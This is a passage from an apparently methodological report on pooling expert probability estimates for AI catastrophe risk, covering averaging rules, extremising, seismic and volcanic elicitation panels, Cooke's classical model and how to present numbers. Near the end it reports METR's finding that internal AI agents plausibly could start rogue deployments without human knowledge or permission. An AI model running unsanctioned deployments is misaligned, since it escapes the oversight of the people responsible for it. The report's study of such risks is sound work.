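When experts estimate a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event, their answers are distributions, and there are two ways to average them. Suppose one expert thinks an incident would cost $1–3 billion and another thinks $9–11 billion, each treating every value in the range as equally likely. The linear pool gives each range a 50% chance. Quantile averaging averages the experts' lowest values, their medians, their highest values and so on, which gives $5–7 billion, a range that both experts rule out. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that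 quantile averaging gives a narrower result and keeps the shape that the experts' distributions share. Quantile averaging suits experts who differ slightly about one scenario, but it would mislead readers if the experts have different scenarios in mind.

### Adding up categories and learning from evidence

The geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up, though someone who divides a risk into categories will expect them to. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, gives an example in which exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, or 97.5% in total. It gives "A or B" 67.5%, though A and B separately add up to only 65%. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third.

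The arithmetic mean respects marginalisation, which means that adding categories together and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling each category and then adding. A risk report that lists mutually exclusive kinds of catastrophe separately needs this property for their pooled probabilities to add up to the pooled total.

A reply to the post suggested scaling the three figures up until they add to 100%. The post's author objected that the probability of A would then depend on whether the experts were also asked about B and C. It would be 32.5% if they were asked only about A and 33.3% if they were asked about all three, although nobody had learned anything new about A.

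The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage when evidence arrives after the experts have answered. Suppose the developer discovers a failure that all seven experts consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each expert should multiply her odds by ten. The organiser gets the same result whether he pools the experts' updated odds or multiplies the old pooled odds by ten.

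| Rule | Experts update, then the organiser pools | The organiser pools, then updates |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.5% | 45.3% |

The geometric mean of the experts' odds gives the same answer whether the odds are updated on new evidence before or after pooling, because evidence that multiplies every expert's odds by ten also multiplies their geometric mean by ten. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity.

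The arithmetic mean can match it, but only if the organiser also changes the weights. An expert who thought a catastrophe more likely also thought this failure more likely, so the failure is evidence that she was right. If the organiser weights each expert by the probability she gave to the failure, the weight of the expert at 40% rises from a seventh to 39%, and the weighted average of the updated answers is 45.3%. Keeping the weights equal after the failure ignores this evidence, so defenders of the arithmetic mean don't consider external Bayesianity a real advantage.

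Genest and Zidek reviewed results of this kind in 1986, Dietrich and List have surveyed them since, and Elkin and Pettigrew cover them at book length in *Opinion Pooling*. With three or more possible outcomes and some technical conditions, only linear pools respect marginalisation and only logarithmic pools are externally Bayesian. A rule with fixed weights can have both properties only if it adopts one expert's view and ignores the rest. These theorems show what an organiser gives up with each rule, but not which rule is best.

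### The dispute over arithmetic and geometric means

The main case for the arithmetic mean rests on treating the experts as rival models. Suppose one of the seven has the right probability and nobody knows which, so each has a one in seven chance of being right. The ordinary rules of probability then give the arithmetic mean, 7.7%. The expert at 40% contributes 5.7 percentage points of that. Anyone who accepts this reasoning but reports 0.95% must believe that this expert's chance of being right is far below one in seven.

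Real experts rarely fit this description. Each usually has part of the evidence and has already allowed for the possibility that her colleagues know better, so an extreme answer may mean that an expert knows more. A reply to the LessWrong post tested this in a simulation. A probability starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives, until the question resolves. Each simulated expert looks at it once, at a random time, and reports it. All the experts are calibrated, but those who look later know more and tend to give answers further from 50%. Averaging log odds gives these answers more influence, and it did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

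The advantage depends on the starting probability. If that is 0.1%, as it might be for a catastrophe, some late observers have seen the probability rise to 40%. An answer close to zero could come from someone who has looked at very little evidence.

Another reply offered a lottery as a counterexample to using the arithmetic mean. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and the tenth person puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. A further reply used the same numbers in an example where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine see a long sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth says one in ten, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the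 virus that causes COVID-19.

Sometimes the right probability lies outside the range of the experts' estimates. For example, three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. The first player looks at her card and puts the third player's chance of winning at 50%, so she can't have the king. The second player looks at her own card and also says 50%, so she doesn't have it either. The third player is certain to win, but any average of the two estimates is 50%. An organiser can only discover this by asking the experts for their reasons.

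Supporters of the geometric mean also point to its record. One of the replies cites yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, where medians and averages of log odds have consistently beaten averages of probabilities. When every answer is below 50%, the geometric mean of odds is never higher than the arithmetic mean, so part of its success may come from correcting forecasts that were too close to 50%. The arithmetic mean might do as well after a similar correction.

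The best way to combine the probabilities also depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the arithmetic mean guarantees a larger improvement over a randomly chosen expert than any other single figure, because a higher figure scores worse if the event doesn't happen and a lower one scores worse if it does. Forecasters also use a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under that score, the geometric mean of odds gives the largest guaranteed improvement, which is 0.084 for the example panel. If the catastrophe happens, the logarithmic score penalizes someone who said 0.01% far more than someone who said 1%, while the Brier score penalizes them almost equally.

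A developer usually needs the probability for a decision, and for most decisions the arithmetic mean is easier to defend than the geometric mean of odds. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, the experts' expected death tolls run from 100 to 400,000 and average about 77,000, which is also the arithmetic mean of their probabilities multiplied by a million. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9,500. Anyone who plans for 9,500 deaths needs a reason beyond the choice of rule to discount the pessimists, such as evidence that they misread the question or have a poor record.

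### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a pooled estimate away from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

extremised odds = oᵃ.

With a = 2, an estimate of 70% becomes 84% and one of 25% becomes 10%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues argued in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) for moving an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end tend to pull an average towards the middle. Each forecaster also keeps her estimate nearer the middle because she knows she lacks some of the evidence, but the group as a whole has more of it.

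An example in the LessWrong post shows that extremising can be justified when experts have different information. Two experts start at 50%. Each finds separate evidence that is three times as likely if the event won't happen as if it will, and moves to 25%. Every average of their answers is 25%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would have odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. Extremising the pooled odds of 1 to 3 by squaring them gives the same result.

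The post then changes the starting point to 10%. If both experts move from there to 25%, each has found evidence for the event, and together their evidence raises the probability to 50%. Squaring the odds would still give 10%, which lowers the estimate when it should rise. The usual formula assumes that forecasters start from 50%, but hardly any do when forecasting catastrophes.

An organiser can allow for this by extremising away from a baseline. If b is the odds at which the experts started, the formula becomes b(o/b)ᵃ. The result for the example panel depends almost entirely on the baseline:

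| Assumed starting point | Pooled estimate before | After extremising with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95% | 0.009% |
| 5% | 0.95% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 0.95% | 8.5% |

The highest result is about 900 times the lowest. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether to start at 5% or 0.1%, and many would struggle to say where they started. Correcting the linear pool's underconfidence raises the same problem, because it means moving the pooled estimate away from the base rate, so an estimate above the base rate should go up.

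The exponent is just as uncertain. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues studied forecasts by 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Extremising improved the Brier score, and the best exponents were between about 1.2 and 3.9. Exponents in that range change a pooled estimate of 70% to anything from 73% to 97%. They change the example panel's estimate, extremised from 50%, to anything from 0.45% down to about one in 80 million.

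In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden derived from theory an exponent for extremising away from a baseline. It approaches 1.73 as the panel grows, and it gives the best worst-case result, provided that each additional expert brings less new information than the one before. But they worked with estimates of quantities, so applying their result to log odds is an extrapolation.

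Extremising also double-counts evidence that the experts share. A panel whose members have all read the same evaluation results has much less private information to combine than a crowd of strangers.

A forecaster who extremises too much on ordinary questions soon finds out from her scores. But for a rare catastrophe, forecasts of 0.95% and 0.009% get nearly the same Brier score every year until the catastrophe happens. A developer that extremises its panel's estimate could therefore announce a risk a hundred times lower without any new evidence of safety, and nobody could show from experience that it was wrong.

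### Averaging before or after multiplying

Many risk models multiply the probabilities of successive steps, as in the earlier example of a biological attack. The organiser can multiply each expert's figures and then average the products, or average the experts' figures at each step and then multiply the averages. The two methods can give very different answers.

Suppose a catastrophe requires an attacker to steal a model and then to use it successfully. One expert puts the theft at 90% and success after a theft at 10%. Another puts the theft at 10% and success at 90%. Both therefore put the overall risk at 9%. Averaging their estimates for each step gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%, nearly three times what either expert believes. The median and the geometric mean of odds also give 50% for each step, so they produce the same 25%.

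For arithmetic means, the difference has a simple formula. If a and b are an expert's probabilities for the two steps, then

average of ab = (average of a)(average of b) + covariance of a and b across the experts.

The covariance here is −0.16, and 25% minus 16 points is 9%. It is negative because the expert who worries more about theft worries less about what follows. If some experts on a panel are optimistic about both steps and others are pessimistic about both, the covariance is positive, and averaging each step before multiplying understates the risk. For example, if one expert answers 90% to both steps and the other answers 10% to both, their overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%, while averaging the steps first again gives 25%.

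More steps make the error worse. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 99% for each of six steps and another gives 10% for each. Multiplying the steps gives overall risks of 94% and one in a million, which average 47%. Averaging the two experts' probabilities at each step and then multiplying gives 2.6%.

An organiser can avoid the problem by keeping each expert's answers together until the end, as SaferAI's simulation does. This isn't possible if the organiser recruits different specialists for different steps, because nobody has answered every question. The organiser then has to assume how the answers to different steps are related, and should state that assumption in the report.

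Averaging before converting between periods causes a similar error. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 10% a year and another at 0.1% a year, and each expects it to stay constant. Over ten years, their figures imply risks of 65% and 1%, which average 33%. Averaging the yearly figures first gives 5.05% a year, or 40% over ten years. The 40% is too high because each year without the event should make people trust the lower estimate more, and a constant 5.05% doesn't account for that. An organiser who needs a ten-year figure should convert each expert's answer before pooling.

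### The essay on "dissolving" AI risk

The choice of mean and the order of pooling both affect the headline estimate in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) if someone builds it. The essay was an entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund whose own estimate was 15% and which had said 3% would be low enough to change its plans.

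In one survey, 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each of six steps that must all happen for AGI to disempower humanity permanently. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The steps were adapted from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith. The average answers ranged from 57% for AI growing powerful enough to disempower nearly everyone to 97% for strong incentives to build AGI. Multiplying the six averages gave a combined probability of 18.7%.

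He then used a simulation to take account of the disagreement at each step:

1. For each of the six steps, draw one respondent's answer at random.
2. Multiply the six answers to get one simulated risk.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Take the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 simulated risks.

The result was 1.6%, and more than half of the simulated risks were below 3%. The author concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world. The skew arises because a single answer of 10% cuts the product tenfold, and no high answer at another step can make up for it, since even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

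However, a skewed distribution doesn't by itself make 1.6% the right summary. Readers of the essay objected that if the simulated risks stand for worlds we might live in, the overall probability has to be their arithmetic mean, which was 9.65%. One reader pointed out that the essay's own results gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7%, so the overall probability can't be 1.6%.

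Another reader gave the example of a bet that wins $80 or loses $20. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with each equally likely. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 9% chance of winning, which would mean an average loss of about $11 per bet. The true chance is 25%, so someone who takes many such bets gains an average of $5 on each.

In reply, the author said that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and that his main point was about the distribution. He gave the example of a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. If the risk is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% for the rest, the owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to move. This is a good reason to investigate why experts disagree, but until the owner finds out, the chance of a fire this year is still 10%, the arithmetic average across all the houses.

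The survey also can't show how many worlds are low-risk. A respondent may answer 50% because she thinks a step depends on pure chance, or because she thinks it is either almost certain or almost impossible and can't tell which. These are different views about the possible worlds, but the simulation uses the same number for both. The spread of simulated risks reflects disagreement between respondents, which may differ from any one respondent's uncertainty.

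The simulation also mixes one person's answer to one step with another person's answer to the next. That removes any tendency for the same people to be pessimistic throughout. The author called this the strongest objection to his method and recalculated the results with each respondent's answers kept together:

| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
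| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Using the geometric mean lowers the result by a factor of six or more, while mixing the answers lowers it by a factor of less than two. Most of the difference between the essay's headline figure and the usual estimates therefore comes from that choice of mean, which the author didn't consider essential to his argument.

That mean also made the headline estimate sensitive to a few very low answers. When the author removed extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, the estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He had already changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because their odds would be zero or infinite. As a result, an answer of 0.1% lowered the estimate more than an answer of 0%.

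The respondents had also estimated the overall risk directly. Those estimates averaged 23.2%, and almost all were above 1.6%. The direct estimates may be too high, or the answers to the six steps may be too low, because people who hedge towards 50% at every step get a tiny product without intending it. To investigate this, the author could have shown each respondent the product of her own six answers and asked which figure she wanted to change.

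## Committee discussion and the weighting of experts

An equal-weight average gives the expert at 40% a seventh of the weight, whether she has seen an alarming test result or misread the question. An organiser can try to improve on this by having the experts argue and then summarising informed opinion, or by testing them on questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who do well. American nuclear regulators and power companies paid for a procedure based on discussion after two of their studies contradicted each other. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands developed the best-known method based on testing, which scientists have used during a volcanic eruption.

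### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

Designers of a nuclear plant need to know how likely the ground is to shake harder than a given level in any year. East of the Rocky Mountains, large earthquakes are so rare that experts interpret the few records very differently. Two studies in 1989 estimated this probability for nearly the same set of plants. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, questioned experts individually and combined their answers for 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute put its geoscientists into teams and had its own analysts estimate ground motion from a weighted set of models.

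*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, but their medians differed much less. A single extreme answer can cause this, as it does on the example panel. The differences mattered for policy, and several years of follow-up work produced no completely satisfactory explanation.

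In 1993 the sponsors of both studies and the Department of Energy set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which concluded that such differences came mostly from procedure rather than earth science. One procedural problem was how to treat outlying experts. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes a past study in which one expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give that view a fifth of the total, enough to dominate the result. But an organiser who reduced its weight would be replacing the panel's judgement with his own.

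### The seismic hazard committee's procedure

The committee's solution was to change what the panel estimates. Experts can agree on a single value, a probability distribution, a distribution that represents the panel as a group, or one that represents the whole informed scientific community. The committee aims for the last. Experts who can't agree about earthquakes may still agree on which views their colleagues hold and how credible each view is. The panel is then a sample of the community, so nobody has to treat its answers as votes.

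This gives the organiser a reason to reduce an outlier's weight. He asks the panel how many other specialists would support the outlying view. If everyone, perhaps including the outlier, agrees that only one in a hundred would, the view gets a weight of 1%. In the example panel, giving the highest answer that weight and dividing the rest equally among the other six lowers the mean from 7.7% to 2.6%. But if the panel thought that 30 in a hundred would support the view, its weight would be 30% and the mean would rise to 13.6%.

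Under the committee's definition, an expert is an outlier only if her estimate is far from the others' and she can't support it with data or reasoning that they find solid. An expert at 40% who can show her colleagues a failed safety test is not an outlier, even if their estimates are much lower.

The committee also separates three roles that earlier studies had confused. A proponent argues for one hypothesis, a resource expert explains a particular data set or method, and an evaluator weighs all the hypotheses. One person can change roles during a study, as long as everyone knows which role she is in. In an AI risk report, the engineer who built a model's safeguards could explain why they should work, and the evaluators could question her before making their estimates.

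A "technical integrator", who may be one person or a small team, is responsible for the result. The committee describes four levels of study:

| Level | What the integrator does | Who evaluates the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the literature and draws on experience | The integrator |
| 2 | Also contacts proponents and resource experts | The integrator |
| 3 | Also brings them together to debate | The integrator |
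| 4 | Organises a formal panel and leads its discussions | The panel, with the integrator combining its judgements |

The sponsor chooses a level for each issue according to how uncertain, disputed and important it is, and how much time and money there is. A study can use Level 3 for one disputed question and Level 1 for everything else. A Level 4 study works roughly like this:

1. Proponents present their models and data to the panel.
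2. The panel members question them and each other. Listeners have to explain an argument back to the person who made it before anyone considers it understood.
3. Each member gives her own estimate, including her uncertainty.
4. Each member then estimates the distribution that the whole informed community would give if it had seen the same evidence.
5. The integrator combines these judgements, documents how, and defends the result.

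The discussions should make it reasonable to weight members equally. This requires members to be equally informed, equally credible, and either independent or about equally dependent on each other. The committee thought independence was unrealistic for people with similar training, so it tries to have members share as much data and reasoning as possible. Sharing may also make their errors more correlated, so each member should still write down a private estimate before the workshops.

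The committee criticized earlier studies for, among other things, using inflexible formulas that sponsors had chosen in advance. This conflicts with the advice to choose a pooling rule before seeing the experts' answers. A risk report can address both concerns by committing to a formula in advance, printing its result next to the integrator's own estimate, and explaining why the two differ.

The integrator has a lot of power, so the committee recommends independent peer review, preferably by people who follow the study from the start. Reviewers who arrive at the end can criticise a bad workshop but can't rerun it. Taking part throughout does, however, make reviewers somewhat less independent. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission later issued NUREG-2117, further guidance that builds on the committee's report. The Commission's regulations require nuclear site studies to address uncertainty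 in their earthquake estimates, and the committee's kind of analysis is one accepted way to do so.

### What experiments show about group discussion

Discussion helps most when a member who sees the right answer can demonstrate it to the others. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil, students had to work out which of four cards to turn over to test a logical rule. Only 9% of those working alone got it right, compared with 75% of the groups.

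People also sometimes follow a majority that is plainly wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time, although people judging alone almost never made the mistake. A panel member estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has much weaker evidence to weigh against her colleagues' opinions than the participants, who could see the lines.

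Groups can also fail to use what their members know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for a post. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided his good points among the members, fewer than a quarter did, although each group as a whole still had all the information. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and a fact known to only one member may never come up.

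Researchers could check the answers in these experiments immediately, which they can't do with estimates of rare events. A 1999 review by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, cited in Aspinall's *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2006), found that both methods relying on interaction and elaborate mathematical models seemed to combine experts' probability judgements less well than simple mathematical methods. That is a reason to keep the plain average of the private estimates even when the panel also meets.

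In the IDEA protocol, experts give private estimates before and after discussion, which reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't bring out facts that only one expert knows. Before the meeting, an organiser can ask each expert to write down what she knows that the others probably don't, and then circulate the answers. If the expert at 40% has seen a worrying test result, the other six should hear about it before they decide how much weight to give her view.

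### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft developed a way to set experts' weights by testing them. They called it the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. It relies on seed questions, which ask about quantities in the experts' own field whose true values the organiser knows or will learn later. It has six steps:

1. The organiser writes the seed questions and the target questions, whose answers nobody knows.
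2. For every question, each expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.
3. The organiser calculates a calibration score from her answers to the seed questions.
4. He calculates an information score, which is higher when her ranges are narrower.
5. He multiplies the two scores to get her weight, and may set it to zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff.
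6. He combines the experts' answers to the target questions in a linear pool with these weights.

An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall into them. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the shares that actually occur s₁ to s₄. The discrepancy is

I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

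The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a discrepancy at least this large by chance. With N seed questions, the organiser calculates it by comparing 2NI with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the score is near 0, chance is a poor explanation for the expert's errors. A score near 1 means that her answers to the seed questions give no reason to doubt her calibration.

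Suppose Anna and Ben answer 20 seed questions about percentages. To keep the arithmetic simple, each gives the same three values every time:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Her or his three values | 20, 50, 80 | 30, 50, 70 |
| True values in the four intervals | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.00014 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Share of the weight | 99.96% | 0.04% |

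The information score compares each expert with someone who considers every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. It uses the same formula as the discrepancy, but replaces s with the expert's probabilities (5%, 45%, 45%, 5%) and p with each interval's share of the whole range. For Anna, those shares are 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. Ben's ranges are narrower, so his information score is more than twice hers, but half of the true values fall outside the ranges he was 90% sure of. Three of the 20 true values fall outside Anna's, which could easily be chance.

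The weights are designed to depend mostly on calibration. Aspinall writes that with 20 seed questions and ten experts, calibration scores can typically vary by a factor of more than 10,000, while information scores seldom vary by more than a factor of three. An expert therefore gains little from giving narrower ranges than she believes. In the long run she does best by stating her real beliefs, as with the Brier score.

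If Anna puts the chance of some event at 1% and Ben puts it at 10%, equal weights give 5.5%, while the earned weights give 1.0%. Analysts often soften such extreme weights by calculating the calibration scores as if there had been fewer seed questions. If the organiser scores the 20 questions as if there had been only a third as many, Anna's weight falls from about 2,500 times Ben's to five times, and the pooled estimate rises to 2.5%. The organiser should choose this setting before he sees the answers to the target questions.

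### Weighting scientists on Montserrat

Volcanologists had reason to want a formal method after a 1976 crisis on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, when the scientists advising the authorities quarrelled in public and lost credibility. The authorities evacuated a large population for several months because of an eruption that never fully developed. Aspinall and Gordon Woo later proposed using Cooke's model in such crises. In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano on nearby Montserrat became active after 400 years of quiet.

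Over the following decade, more than 70 scientists and technical staff worked at the island's observatory, and nearly all of them took part in the elicitations. Aspinall reports that the team had written the seed questions hastily in the first weeks. The questions tested judgement about volcanic hazards more than scholarship. One was about the percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash, and another was about the cost of a well-known evacuation.

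With the calibration test at full strength, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Halving the effective number of seed questions cut the ratio to 174, and reducing the number to a third cut the ratio to 27. Aspinall observes that the people who commission such studies often find a narrower range of weights easier to accept. Narrowing the range may be sensible when the seed questions are rough, but the weights then partly reflect what the participants will tolerate.

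The team used the method to estimate the probabilities of different eruptions and how many people they might kill. They could then calculate, for instance, how much the risk would fall if the boundary of the exclusion zone were moved further from the volcano. Because everyone answered semi-confidentially and was weighted by the same procedure, local technicians had a say they probably wouldn't have had in a traditional hierarchy. Aspinall, who introduced the method on the island, writes that all the volcanologists involved received it favourably. This is evidence that scientists can use the method in an emergency, but not that the weighted forecasts were more accurate than unweighted ones would have been, a comparison Aspinall doesn't make.

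### Whether earned weights beat equal weights

Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 expert panels that had used the classical model over 17 years, nearly all with seed questions. Analysts use seed questions both to weight the experts and to check the combined estimate. But using the same questions for both gives performance weighting an unfair advantage over equal weighting.

Cross-validation avoids this by using some of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the others to test the result. In an analysis of 33 studies from after 2006, researchers set the weights on 80% of the questions and repeated the test for every such split. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be about 0.001.

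However, that analysis measured success by the product of calibration and information, the same quantity that determines the weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) also tested single best guesses, and found that the median of the performance-weighted distribution improved predictions by 43% and the median of the equally weighted one by 29%. Equal weights therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement without seed questions. Cooke and his colleagues also warn that averaging the experts' quantiles, instead of their distributions, makes predictions worse.

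The remaining dispute is largely about whether the gain is worth the work. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding". Victoria Hemming, an ecologist who has tested performance weights in a case study, leaves decision-makers to judge whether the weights justify the time and effort. A typical elicitation has taken between one month and one year of total working time, according to Aspinall, and needs a trained analyst.

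Some sponsors also dislike excluding experts. In a British study of dam safety with eleven experts, the sponsors insisted that at least six keep some weight. Dropping the other five changed the results only modestly for most questions, because their weights were already low. An organiser can make the same check by removing one expert at a time and reporting how far the estimate moves.

### What either method would need for AI risk

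A committee can represent the informed community only if someone defines who belongs to that community. Seismologists can roughly agree on who belongs to theirs. For AI risk, the community might include engineers who train models, biologists, security specialists and people who study loss of control, and these groups may view the expert who gave 40% very differently. An integrator who can choose the community can therefore influence how much weight she gets. He should define the community before the panel meets and show how the pooled estimate changes under other reasonable definitions.

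The panel also needs to see the evidence. The seismic committee's idea of an informed community depends on everyone having the same data, but a developer may refuse to share its test results even with the panel. Specialists who haven't seen those results can't represent informed opinion about the developer's model. The integrator should have no financial stake in the answer, because his discretion over the weights could otherwise bias the result, however carefully the panel was chosen.

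The pace of AI development is another problem. Developers replace their models every few months, but a full seismic study can cost more than a million dollars, and the committee wanted its results to stay valid for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. A developer could run a Level 4 study of questions that change slowly, such as how many groups want to carry out a biological attack, and use Level 2 or 3 studies to update the estimates for each new model. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can list and bound the ways a nuclear plant fails, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI, so even a careful panel may miss an important scenario. Experts may also still disagree after more discussion, as participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did after months of debate.

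Performance weights depend above all on good seed questions. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration for AI, but they list calibrated expert judgement on a large scale among the things that researchers still have to develop. A seed question should resemble the target question, its answer should be clear, and none of the experts should already know it. Developers have plenty of material for such questions in their unpublished tests. For example, an organiser could ask:

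- In what percentage of 1,000 recorded attempts did testers get past the model's safeguards?
- How many hours did a team of professional hackers need to complete a certain exercise with the model's help, and how many without it?
- What percentage of the tasks in a new benchmark did the model complete when an outside evaluator ran it?

Employees may have seen the results of tests that have already finished, so the organiser should use tests that finish after the experts have answered. Someone outside the company should choose the questions, since questions about software would favour different experts from questions about laboratory biology.

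Seed questions about test results cover only the early steps towards a catastrophe. An expert who predicts those results well may know nothing about how terrorists choose their weapons or how quickly a government would contain an epidemic. Even good seed questions about those subjects would mostly test whether true values fall inside her 90% ranges, not whether she can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. If events she calls 0.1% likely actually happen 1% of the time, there is still a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of 100 such independent events happens.

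Performance weights are therefore easiest to defend for the steps that the seed questions resemble, such as how often the safeguards fail. For the overall probability of a catastrophe, the organiser has little basis for departing from equal weights. An organiser who also prints a weighted estimate should publish the seed questions and the scores, so that readers can judge whether a good score is a reason to trust an expert's estimate for a disaster that has never happened.

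## Deciding what to print: words, ranges, a median or the full distribution

Once the organiser has the seven estimates, he has to decide what readers will see. He could call the risk "low", give a range of 0.01% to 40%, or print the median of 1%, the mean of 7.7% or all seven answers. He could defend any of these as accurate, but readers who see "low" will worry much less than readers who see 7.7%.

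### How readers interpret words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but learned that a senior reader at the State Department had assumed much lower odds. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

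Kent told this story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and proposed tying each phrase to a range of percentages. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes a later test in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the phrase for probability. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on most of the other phrases.

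A fixed scale helps only if it has enough steps where the estimates lie. Kent's lowest range, "almost certainly not", covers about 2% to 12%, so five of the example panel's seven answers are at or below its lower end. The UN's climate panel uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything from 0% to 1%, so AI risks of 0.01% and 1% would get the same label, although the second is a hundred times the first. A risk report that uses words would need its own scale, perhaps with a separate term for every factor of ten.

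Even a carefully chosen word can leave a reader unsure how probable a risk is, as in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them "highly robust". The executive summary gives no probability for either conclusion.

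Two people could agree with all of this even if one puts the chance of a resulting catastrophe at 0.01% and the other at 1%. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the first expects 100 deaths and the second 10,000. METR was assessing what the agents could do, and "plausibly" is a reasonable word for that, but a company deciding how much to spend on security also needs to know how likely the harm is. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially" within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. Without a number or a defined scale, readers will find it hard to tell whether the increase was as large as METR expected.

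Words can also mix a probability with an opinion about which probabilities matter. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. He sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. He may mean 30%, or only 2% if he considers that far too high.

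Numbers also let readers follow changes of mind that phrases like "distinct possibility" would hide. President Biden used that phrase on 28 January 2022 to describe the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on the day Biden spoke and 70% two weeks later. Russia invaded on 24 February.

### The objection that numbers make guesses look like measurements

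The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from AI as Normal Technology that they reissued in 2026 with a new preface. They think that putting a probability on existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) gives vague fears "a facade of quantification". Most probabilities people see come from a tested method, so readers trust a number more than a phrase, even when the number is a guess.

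Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. The insurer's choice of cases might change the estimate by 20%, which is tolerable. For extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

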